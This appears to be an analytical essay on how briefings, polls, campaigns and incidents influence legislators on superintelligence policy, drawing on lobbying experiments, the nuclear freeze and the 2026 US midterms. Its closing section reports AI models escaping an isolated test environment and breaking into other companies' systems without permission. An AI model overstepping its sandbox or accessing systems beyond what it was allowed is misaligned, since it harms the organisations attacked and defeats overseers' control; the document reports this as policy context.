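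The staffer brought a one-page summary of each bill. One bill would have helped students in military officer training. Their training courses used up the limited credit hours that a public scholarship would cover, so they could lose two semesters of funding. The bill's summary explained the current law, the problem, the proposed fix and its cost of at least $200,000 a year. Zelizer wanted to test information without social pressure, so the staffer told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups thought of them.

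All 76 members agreed to a meeting, and the staffer briefed 74 of them in person within three weeks, so Zelizer's result covers members with little interest in the subject as well as keen ones. By contrast, ControlAI has met only about one in ten of the UK legislators it wrote to.

Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the bills they weren't. After adjusting for differences between bills and between members, Zelizer estimates that a briefing raised the cosponsorship rate by 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4), an increase of about 60% over the rate without a briefing. Members are selective about cosponsoring. They cosponsor far fewer bills than they vote for, and Richard Lugar, a former US senator, called cosponsorships "very carefully considered declarations of where a legislator stands".

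One of the sixteen bills contained a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected only after the briefings. Among members who had not been briefed on the bill, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it. Cosponsorship was 16 points lower among briefed members, and support in the vote was 17 points lower. These estimates are uncertain because they come from one bill and about 19 briefed members. Still, they suggest that the staffer was informing members, and not just making them more favorable to any bill discussed.

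The same thing could happen with superintelligence. A thorough briefing might make an MP more worried about AI but less willing to support Alex Sobel's bill, because the MP would also learn how much AI research the bill would restrict.

Zelizer's experiment also took place in favourable conditions. None of the legislature's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and it no longer had a veterans committee. Members had little information on a cause that hardly any politician wants to be seen opposing, and the staffer had little competition in supplying it.

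### Who gives the briefing

The following year, Zelizer and two colleagues returned to what appears to be the same legislature and added an outside advocate. He was a disabled veteran who had once been an intern there, knew many of the members and campaigned for veterans' causes. The researchers randomly assigned some members to the advocate and others to the caucus staffer, and both men gave the same information about the same 16 bills. The advocate met 22 of his 24 members, and the staffer met 25 of his 29.

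Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) estimate in *The Limits of Lobbying* that the advocate's briefings changed cosponsorship by −1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so the effect was probably between −5 and +3 points. Any increase in cosponsorship was therefore probably small.

Members cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer briefed them on, compared with 16.3% in the control group. But by chance, two bills that were popular anyway had appeared unusually often among his. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated his effect at 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1.

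They conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan insider more than a lobbyist, which is plausible, but this experiment alone doesn't establish it. An effect of 4.0 points with that standard error could easily be zero. The gap between the staffer and the advocate was about 5 points, with a standard error of nearly 4 if we treat the two estimates as independent, so the gap could also be due to chance. The main evidence for the staffer's influence is the previous year's experiment, which had a similar but more precise result.

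The same paper describes three experiments in a Northern state whose legislature is full-time and well paid:

- In 2016, a college's in-house lobbyist emailed 210 legislators and asked them to tweet their support for student aid and building grants. For each of the two programmes, he sent a randomly chosen group a one-page research report as well. Legislators with the report tweeted 1.4% of the time and those without it 2.9%.
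- In 2017, he repeated this with 206 legislators and sent the report by post as well as email. The rates were 2.4% with the report and 3.4% without it.
- In 2018, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed about half of 196 legislators and left the rest alone. Nobody in either group tweeted.

The first two of these are narrower tests than the paper's title suggests. Everyone received the request and only some received the research, so the comparison shows that adding a page of research to the request made no difference. It provides little evidence about whether asking works. The 2018 experiment did compare contact with no contact, but it produced no tweets at all, so we learn more from it about the request than about lobbying. The advocate's briefings are therefore the most relevant result for ControlAI. Like ControlAI, he was an outsider with a cause who met members in person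 and hoped they would put their names to something.

ControlAI might do better than the advocate because it relies heavily on the authority of famous scientists. But the advocate also had some authority, as a disabled veteran talking about veterans, and it doesn't seem to have helped him.

Lobbyists may also have more influence at other stages. Camp and colleagues point out that their partners lobbied on measures that were already largely written, and might have achieved more by helping to draft them or by winning over a committee chair. ControlAI did that kind of work on Sobel's shutdown amendment. These experiments can't show whether it worked, because they tested only attempts to win over many members at once.

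### Does support spread between colleagues?

ControlAI's theory is that each signature makes the next one easier to get. Zelizer studied a similar process called cue-taking, in which a legislator follows a trusted colleague on a subject the colleague knows better.

Cue-taking is hard to measure because legislators choose their friends. Two members who vote alike may be influencing each other, or they may be friends because they already agree. Zelizer had chosen at random which members to brief on which bills, and many members shared an office. If a member became more likely to cosponsor a bill after an officemate's briefing on it, friendship between like-minded people couldn't explain the change.

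Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018) give results for the second year's experiment, apparently for the 62 members who could be analysed this way. The estimates adjust for differences between bills and between members.

| Who heard about the bill, and from whom | Change in the member's cosponsorship (points) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The member, from the staffer | 4.4 | 3.7 |
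| The officemate, from the staffer | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| The member, from the advocate | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| The officemate, from the advocate | 4.4 | 3.0 |

Only the 6.4-point effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, and barely. The estimated effect is larger for officemates of the people briefed than for those people themselves, but the true effect probably isn't, and the difference is small enough that it could be chance. Still, the estimates suggest that much of a briefing's effect reaches people who didn't attend.

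Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* draws on more than 2,000 observations from both years' experiments and concludes that cues shape a large share of policy positions, mostly late in the life of a bill. Cues also add to what members learn from briefings rather than merely replacing it. Zelizer's plainer account, *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019), argues that changing one legislator's mind can lead others to follow.

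The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes related evidence from Congress, where Christian Fong studied members who joined a new committee mid-term. Colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with them began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. The newcomers had presumably become better informed, while their friendships hadn't changed. This suggests that one member who knows the subject and has respected colleagues may help a campaign on superintelligence more than several who only signed on.

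State legislators already take cues from each other on AI. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, started a chat in which nine Democratic legislators from seven states share information and advice. Bores said that lobbyists had been going from state to state and "sometimes saying different things to different people". Members can catch these inconsistencies by comparing what they were told, which would make it easier for trusted colleagues to influence them than for outside lobbyists.

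Support would grow by itself only if each new supporter brought in at least one more on average, and these results don't show that. With an effect of 6.4 points, briefing about sixteen members who each have one officemate would produce one extra supporter among the officemates. If each supporter had several close colleagues and brought in half a supporter on average, ten new supporters would bring in five, those five would bring in two or three, and the total would level off at about twenty. ControlAI's growth in 2025, followed by a slowdown, is compatible with this pattern, though its published totals aren't enough to establish that cue-taking was the cause.

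### Constituents, donors and dinners

Legislators also respond to information about voters. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending plans for a special session of the legislature. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results from their own districts. *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?* reports that these legislators were "much more likely to vote in line with constituent opinion" than the others.

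This experiment measured how legislators voted, not just what positions they stated. But the survey results moved them toward their constituents' views, so a poll helps a campaign only where voters agree with the campaign. If MPs behave like New Mexico legislators, a poll of an MP's own constituency might work better than the national poll ControlAI brings to its briefings.

Camp and colleagues summarise two other experiments on persuading legislators. In one, by Yan, a phone call from an interest group's staffer didn't make state legislators more likely to support the group's legislation, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, by Grose and co-authors, lobbyists talked to legislators' staff about an item in the education budget. The legislators' public support for the item rose by 12 points when the lobbyists took the staff to dinner, but the same approach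 in the capitol building didn't work.

Twelve points is a large effect, and an uncomfortable one for anyone who hopes legislators respond to the quality of an argument. It could mean that staff listen more carefully away from the office, or that they do favours for people who buy them dinner.

Money may also help a campaign get a meeting. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found in a randomised experiment that campaign contributions make it easier to get access to congressional officials, although some other experiments suggest otherwise. AI companies can afford to give much more than the groups that warn about superintelligence. Zelizer's experiment supplied the meetings, so it didn't measure this advantage.

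### What 100 briefings would produce

Suppose a campaign briefs 100 lawmakers on a bill that is already public, and the effects are the same as in these experiments.

| Kind of contact | Extra supporters per 100 lawmakers | Approximate 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dinner with the lawmaker's staff | 12 | Not reported by Camp and colleagues |
| Briefing by a caucus staffer, first experiment | 5 | 2 to 8 |
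| Briefing by a caucus staffer, second experiment | 4 | −2 to 10 |
| Briefing by an outside advocate | −1 | −5 to 3 |

If the dinners are excluded, the credible range for a briefing is zero to about five extra supporters. If each of the 100 briefed legislators also had one close colleague who hadn't been briefed, cue-taking might add another six supporters, with a range from almost none to about twelve.

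If briefings win five extra supporters per hundred legislators briefed, briefing all 650 MPs would add about 33 supporters for a bill. That's more than enough to sponsor an amendment or get a debate, but only about a tenth of the votes needed for a majority in the Commons. The gain might be zero if a campaigner's briefings work no better than the veterans' advocate's did.

ControlAI's rate of 48.5% is roughly ten times the best estimate in the table, but it includes everyone who signed after a meeting, whatever their reasons. Zelizer's 5 points measure only the difference that a briefing made.

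ControlAI's briefings probably added more than 5 points. If they added only 5, about 43 of every 100 lawmakers it met would have signed without the meeting, perhaps after an email. But of the roughly 1,500 UK legislators who received ControlAI's emails and never had a meeting, at most 45 signed, or about 3%. They were probably less interested than the lawmakers who agreed to meet, but that alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap between their 3% and the 48.5% among lawmakers ControlAI met.

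These numbers allow only a rough estimate, but a meeting probably adds well over 5 percentage points to the chance that a willing listener signs a mild statement. Some of that increase comes from being asked face to face rather than from the argument. In Zelizer's experiment, any member could find and cosponsor the bills without help, but few MPs would have come across ControlAI's statement unless ControlAI had sent it to them.

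The experiments are a better guide to harder requests, such as backing a ban. By September 2026, Sobel's bill was public and MPs could learn about superintelligence from the news. By that point, briefings had to change what MPs were willing to do about a bill they could already find, which is close to what the veterans briefings did.

### How far the results apply to superintelligence

According to Zelizer, information increases support mainly by reducing uncertainty. Legislators avoid putting their names to bills they don't understand, which might have hidden costs or angry opponents. Once they know what a veterans bill does and what it costs, they are more comfortable supporting it.

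A briefing on superintelligence can't do this in the same way, because nobody can tell an MP how likely a catastrophe is or when it might happen. Some MPs will leave more uncertain than they arrived. That uncertainty could make them more cautious about AI or about endorsing a claim that might embarrass them. The veterans experiments don't show which reaction is more common.

Zelizer also found that information influenced members most on bills they were already inclined to support for ideological reasons. Nearly every legislator wants to help veterans, but on AI, a member who sees the technology mainly as a source of growth, or as a race with China, may draw the opposite conclusion from the same briefing. If superintelligence becomes a party issue, fewer members will be inclined to listen. Jacobson and colleagues, who study how new issues become partisan, observe that early AI policymaking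 in the United States appeared bipartisan.

In a third experiment, Zelizer assigned legislators to discuss bills in groups, which seems to have made the coalitions behind the bills less partisan. So it may be better to brief members of different parties together than one at a time. The House Homeland Security Committee did something like this when it opened its demonstration of jailbroken models to every member.

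Results also depend on how big a commitment legislators are asked to make. They readily support measures that seem harmless. In 1971, the Texas House of Representatives voted unanimously to commend Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his "unconventional techniques involving population control". The member who proposed the resolution wanted to show that his colleagues didn't read what they passed. Cosponsoring a veterans bill is a bigger commitment than that vote was, and signing ControlAI's statement probably falls somewhere between the two. Supporting a ban with life sentences, which the government opposes and which could drive away investment, is a much bigger commitment than any of them. An effect measured on small requests is probably too high for large ones.

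The effect could be larger or smaller in national politics than in state politics. Members of Congress have more staff and hear from more lobbyists than the state legislators Zelizer's staffer briefed, so one more page of information should matter less to them. British MPs have few staff, so Parliament is more like the Southern legislature. But parties in both Congress and Parliament discipline their members on important votes, and a persuaded backbencher may still follow the whip.

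Finally, the experiments covered short periods, whereas ControlAI has been contacting the same people for two years. The Northern experiments provide a small test of persistence, because the same lobbyist sent reports on the same programmes two years running. Legislators who received the report in neither year tweeted 2.4% of the time, those who received it once 3.2%, and those who received it in both years 1.2%. Repetition didn't help, though these were one-page reports rather than ongoing contact with one person.

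### A test that ControlAI could run

No known experiment has randomly assigned legislators to a briefing on superintelligence or on any other catastrophic risk from AI. One would be fairly easy to run, because ControlAI already can't meet everybody at once. ControlAI could take the next 80 lawmakers who agree to a meeting, brief 40 of them, chosen by lottery, straight away, and ask the other 40 to wait three months. It would email the statement to both groups on the same day.

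If about 3% of the waiting group signed, a trial with 40 lawmakers in each group would detect an effect of 20 percentage points or more about four times out of five, by the usual statistical standard. ControlAI's conversion rate suggests an effect at least that large. Detecting an effect as small as Zelizer's 5 points would take more than 300 lawmakers in each group, which is more UK lawmakers than ControlAI has met in two years.

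The same design could test who should give the briefing. The nearest British equivalents of the caucus staffer are advisers at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology and scientists at AISI. They could give half of the lawmakers the information that ControlAI gives the other half, but without asking them to sign. The researchers would then need a measure of success other than signatures, such as whether members asked ministers about loss of control in the following months.

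## Does public pressure move legislators on AI?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and have said so in polls since at least 2023. For years politicians had little reason to act on this, because few people based their vote on it. By the November 2026 midterms, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice. But much of voters' anger was about data centres and jobs, and there is far less evidence that fear of losing control of superintelligence changed any votes.

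Legislators consider both what voters want on an issue and how much that issue affects whom voters choose, which political scientists call its salience. A legislator can safely ignore a view held by 80% of constituents if none of them would switch sides over it, but can lose a close seat over a view held by 5% if all of them would.

### What people say they want

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast.

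About eight in ten also said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. That is close to the loss-of-control claim, but the question is easy to agree with, and nearly as many people said the same about protecting workers. The order of priorities is more informative than the 80%, since only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down.

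Other pollsters have asked about the pace of AI in different ways. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) covers a YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours caution. Fox News asked voters to choose between caution and staying ahead of China. A later Fox poll, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, used wording close to the AP-NORC question.

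| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov for AIPI, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Fox News, late January | Voters | Too quickly, about right or too slowly | 59%, 33% and 6% |
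| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |

These results don't show a steep rise in concern. The two most similar questions produced 59% and 64%, a small gap between polls of slightly different groups. In Fox's own polling, the share of people who were extremely or very worried rose 7 points in two years, to 63%. Most of the public already wanted caution in 2023, so a change in preferences can't explain why AI became a much bigger election issue in 2026.

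Wording affects poll results on AI most when the question involves China. The Fox question of December 2025 made people choose between caution and winning the race, and far more chose caution. In September 2026, YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS and allowed them to support both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most wanted the US to develop AI faster than China, but the prevailing view was also that development should slow down. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Legislators can cite different parts of this result to support either restraining AI companies or helping them.

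Voters worry about superintelligence when a pollster brings it up. In AIPI's July 2023 poll, three in four Democrats and Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In an AIPI poll of 1,118 Americans that September, 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. In the CBS poll, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Many members of Congress were also more concerned about misuse.

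Polls show no clear public preference about whether Congress or someone else should act on AI. In December 2025, 28% of voters polled said the technology industry should oversee it, 26% said state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

### How much AI weighs against other issues

Few people bring up AI unless pollsters mention it. More than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats told Ipsos earlier in 2026 that AI development should slow down and that government should regulate it. But Alec Tyson, the firm's lead pollster, said that when people name what is on their minds, AI and data centres "aren't rising to the top of the list — at least not yet" (interview in techyes, 2026). Noah Daponte-Smith of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, predicted that AI would be "background music" in 2026 and make people more anxious about the economy, according to GZERO Media's *AI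 will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*.

Polls closer to the election showed a similar pattern. In a Marquette University poll, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported the day before the vote that respondents to a national AP-NORC survey ranked the economy and living costs well above AI.

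Public opinion on data centres moved quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which the public was evenly split. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports 49% opposition early in 2026 and 61% by the summer, although those figures may come from different pollsters.

A data centre is a more concrete target for public opposition than superintelligence. Residents can see and hear it, attend a council meeting about it, and blame it for a higher electricity bill. Even a small increase can change people's minds. When one pollster told supporters of a local data centre that it would cost their household $5 a month, nearly a third withdrew their support. At $50 a month, only a third still backed it.

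### Which messages change minds

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how people respond to warnings about AI itself in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they randomly showed participants headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People remained much more concerned about the present harms.

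This finding answers a common objection to campaigns about superintelligence, that they draw attention away from problems AI is already causing. It doesn't show that a headline changes how anyone votes. It also doesn't show that the effect lasts, because people gave their opinions minutes after reading the headline.

Research on other subjects suggests that some of the effect would last. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby report that roughly half of the initial change in readers' views on American policy remained after ten days, with little further loss by thirty. Participants read whole articles, so a headline seen in passing would probably have a weaker effect. A years-long campaign can repeat its message, although opponents also have time to respond.

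### The nuclear freeze

The main precedent for turning public fear of a technology into pressure on Congress is the American campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was easy to understand, and because it would have bound both sides, supporters could answer people who feared falling behind the Soviet Union.

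The nuclear freeze campaign began with local votes. In November 1980, three state senate districts in western Massachusetts backed a freeze with about 59% of the vote, and many of the same towns voted for Ronald Reagan that day. More than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed it in March 1982. On 12 June that year, up to a million people marched to a rally in New York's Central Park, the largest political demonstration the country had seen. That autumn, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine.

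Members of the House noticed the public pressure for a nuclear freeze. In August 1982, freeze supporters lost a House vote 204 to 202. On 4 May 1983, the House passed a freeze resolution 278 to 149. Democrats had gained 26 seats in the meantime, but that can't explain all 76 extra votes. The new text was also easier to support, because an amendment allowed the freeze to lapse if the United States and the Soviet Union didn't then reduce their arsenals.

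The freeze resolution was not binding, and the Senate rejected its own version that October. Three weeks after passing the resolution, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile that a freeze would have stopped. The House has 435 seats, so at least 82 members must have voted for both. They took a popular position and then used their formal powers against it. A campaign on superintelligence that counts signatures could easily mistake a position for a promise to act.

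In 1985 Congress capped the MX at 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted. The freeze movement probably contributed to the cap, though members also doubted that the missile's silos could survive a Soviet attack.

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war. Supporters of a nuclear freeze hoped that it would convert the public, and some conservatives feared that it would. William Adams and colleagues polled people shortly before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in views on arms policy (*Before and After The Day After*, 1986). Other researchers found that the film made viewers think and worry about nuclear war more, so it may have raised the issue's salience more than it raised support for a freeze. Most Americans already supported a freeze, and few viewers could have needed a film to learn that nuclear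 war would be terrible. A film about losing control of AI might change more minds, because people know less about the subject, but it would have to be fiction about something that has never happened.

The 1984 election was a better test of how much voters cared about a nuclear freeze. Polls had put support at around 70% or more, and the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, backed it, but Reagan opposed it and carried 49 states. Most people who wanted a freeze evidently cared more about other things, or trusted Reagan to deal with the Soviet Union anyway.

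### Did the campaign change Reagan's policy?

Reagan never accepted the freeze, but his policy changed. He entered office sceptical of arms control and planning a large nuclear build-up. In 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a class of missiles.

The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the anti-nuclear movement much of the credit in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003). Reagan did begin to talk differently as the movement grew. In an April 1982 radio address, he told people protesting against nuclear war "I'm with you" and said such a war could not be won and must never be fought. The next month he proposed talks on cutting long-range missiles. Robert McFarlane, who became his national security adviser, later recalled that officials saw the nuclear freeze campaign as a threat to congressional funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election.

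Paul Lettow argues in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the campaign and built up the arsenal to make the Soviets negotiate. On this view, protesters were demanding something he already wanted and objecting to his way of getting it. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates the change to around the end of 1983 and attributes it largely to several frights that autumn. They included a briefing on the American nuclear war plan and a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack. Reagan also saw *The Day After* before it aired and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who didn't take power until 1985.

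These explanations are compatible. Reagan may have already hated nuclear weapons and still offered talks sooner because the freeze was popular. The case for the movement's influence is strongest on the timing of the talks and on Congress, where legislators changed their votes within nine months. Its influence on the treaty is hardest to show, because the treaty came years after the movement's peak and needed a Soviet leader willing to sign. If the same holds for AI, public pressure could get a government to start negotiating earlier without determining what it agrees to.

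### Statements, emails and a new freeze

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon on the right, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

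The institute also polled 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never exist or not exist until it was proven safe and controllable. Some of that 64% would therefore accept superintelligence under certain conditions. Only 5% backed fast development with little regulation. An AP-NORC poll a year later also produced a figure of 64%, but it asked about the pace of AI in general.

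Politicians who already agree with a public statement like this can cite it, as Alex Sobel probably did. Such statements put little pressure on other legislators, because they can't tell how many signatories live in their constituency or would base their vote on the issue.

An email from a constituent shows where the sender lives. ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the UK, and gives them tools for writing to politicians. Its UK subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. By lgonza's estimate, these led to five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. In the Big Ask climate campaign, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, or roughly 500 people for each MP who signed.

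The comparison makes the Big Ask look more effective than it was, since a coalition of more than 100 organisations was lobbying MPs at the same time. Emails may also have made some MPs more willing to accept a briefing, which lgonza's estimate leaves out. Emails can work when the request is narrower. Daniel Bergan found that an email campaign made New Hampshire legislators more likely to vote for a workplace smoking ban. But 10,000 emails come to about 15 per MP if they all went to the Commons, and an MP's office can get that many in a week about a local planning dispute.

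A group called Irreplaceable started a more ambitious effort in the first week of December 2026. According to the Associated Press, it is spending at least $1 million on a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. He expects the position of those who want AI development left unrestricted to "break dramatically" once it starts to weaken.

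Irreplaceable has some advantages over the nuclear freeze campaign it copies. A majority already thinks AI is moving too fast, and some company leaders have asked for a slower pace. But the nuclear freeze was meant to bind both the United States and the Soviet Union. To win support for a halt in America alone, Irreplaceable would have to persuade people who want AI development to slow down but also want to stay ahead of China. They might accept a halt that bound both countries, if inspectors could verify it. The campaign also does not yet have an equivalent of the local votes that gave the nuclear freeze its momentum, although opponents of data centres do.

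### The money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, accounted for most of the spending on AI policy. People who run AI companies helped fund both. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

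NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives these totals, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

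Leading the Future's win rate of 85%, against 59% for Public First, is weak evidence of its influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats. By late October, the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, where fewer people vote and many voters know little about the candidates.

Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his June primary for a seat in Congress, even though his supporters at Public First had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. Many people treated the loss as proof that the industry could punish its critics, but money may have mattered on both sides without deciding the race. The fight also hurt the winning side. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million, and in October Leading the Future's only named Democratic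 funder distanced himself from the group.

Other results suggest that spending had limited effect once voters were paying attention. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Groups on the other side had mixed results. Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates backed by the AI industry, spent more than $1 million against two candidates, both of whom lost. However, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* (UA.News) reports that several Republicans supported by Public First were also defeated.

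These sums were small by the standards of the election. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### Did AI move votes?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 elections. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. American networks have usually shared an exit poll, so the two results may not be independent.

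Voters can call an issue a major factor without having changed sides because of it. Exit polls let people name several major factors, and someone who was always going to vote Democratic can sincerely name data centres as one. Most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed having a new one nearby, and they still voted mainly for Republicans, so their opposition generally didn't outweigh party loyalty.

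The election also has simpler explanations. In a separate analysis of its exit polls, CBS News (2026) attributes the result to inflation, the economy and disapproval of Trump, and doesn't mention AI. A poll commissioned by Climate Power, an environmental campaign group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). In AP-NORC's September poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI. Democrats may have gained one during the campaign, but Climate Power has an interest in persuading politicians that they did.

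Candidates acted as if the issue mattered. Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all taken a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Measuring how many votes this won them would require comparing them with Democrats in similar states who said little about data centres, since a national swing against Trump would have helped both groups.

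Local ballots are the clearest evidence of public opinion. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures on restricting data centres and sided against the industry in all but one, according to a count cited by The Free Press Journal. These votes show what people in those places prefer, but they reveal less about how much the issue matters to them, because voters can support a measure without giving up their preferred party. Nuclear freeze measures also won nearly all their ballots, yet Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won re-election in a landslide two years later.

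Legislators act on what they believe about voters, before political scientists can settle how many votes AI moved. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to be "much more frightened" of opposing voters on AI than of the industry's spending. Representative Greg Casar, who co-wrote the bill to ban superintelligence, called the election results an "early tremor" of a bigger earthquake. Both men want more regulation, but The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* also reports that the Democratic victories and public concern have made safety legislation more likely.

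Members' fear of voters may not push them toward the policies that superintelligence campaigners want. Some candidates did talk about extinction, including Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who mentioned it in his victory speech. But a member can satisfy angry constituents by blocking a data centre or protecting them from higher electricity bills. Such measures could slow frontier AI a little by making computing power scarcer, although some analysts cited by The Free Press Journal said that projects might move to other states, which would weaken that effect.

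## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change in the US Congress?

In the second half of 2026, AI systems broke into real companies' computers, and some of the people who build them warned that the technology could kill everyone. Dozens of members of Congress called for action, and a few wrote much stronger bills than anyone had proposed in the spring. By early December Congress hadn't passed any of them, mainly because President Trump and the Republican leaders didn't want binding rules.

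### How an event becomes a law

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed congressional staff, officials and lobbyists to find out why the US government takes up some subjects and neglects others. He argues in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that three conditions must be met at the same time. People in government must see something as a problem they should deal with, somebody must have a workable proposal ready, and the politics must be favourable, which depends on the public mood and on who holds office. Each condition develops mostly on its own, so specialists may work on a proposal for years before there is a problem to attach it to. When all three are met, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly.

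In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the events that can open such a window. He defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm must fall on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at about the same time. He looked at earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event had more effect when organised groups were ready to use it. Seismologists and engineers pressed Congress for better preparation after earthquakes, but no comparable group did so after hurricanes.

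One of his cases, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, closely parallels the AI debate. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for about 14 years, partly because members disagreed over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Even though people could watch the disaster on television and a proposal was already waiting, the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months to become law, in August 1990. It left the states free to be stricter.

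### From the break-in to the hearings

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that its models had got into three organisations' systems without permission, and Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

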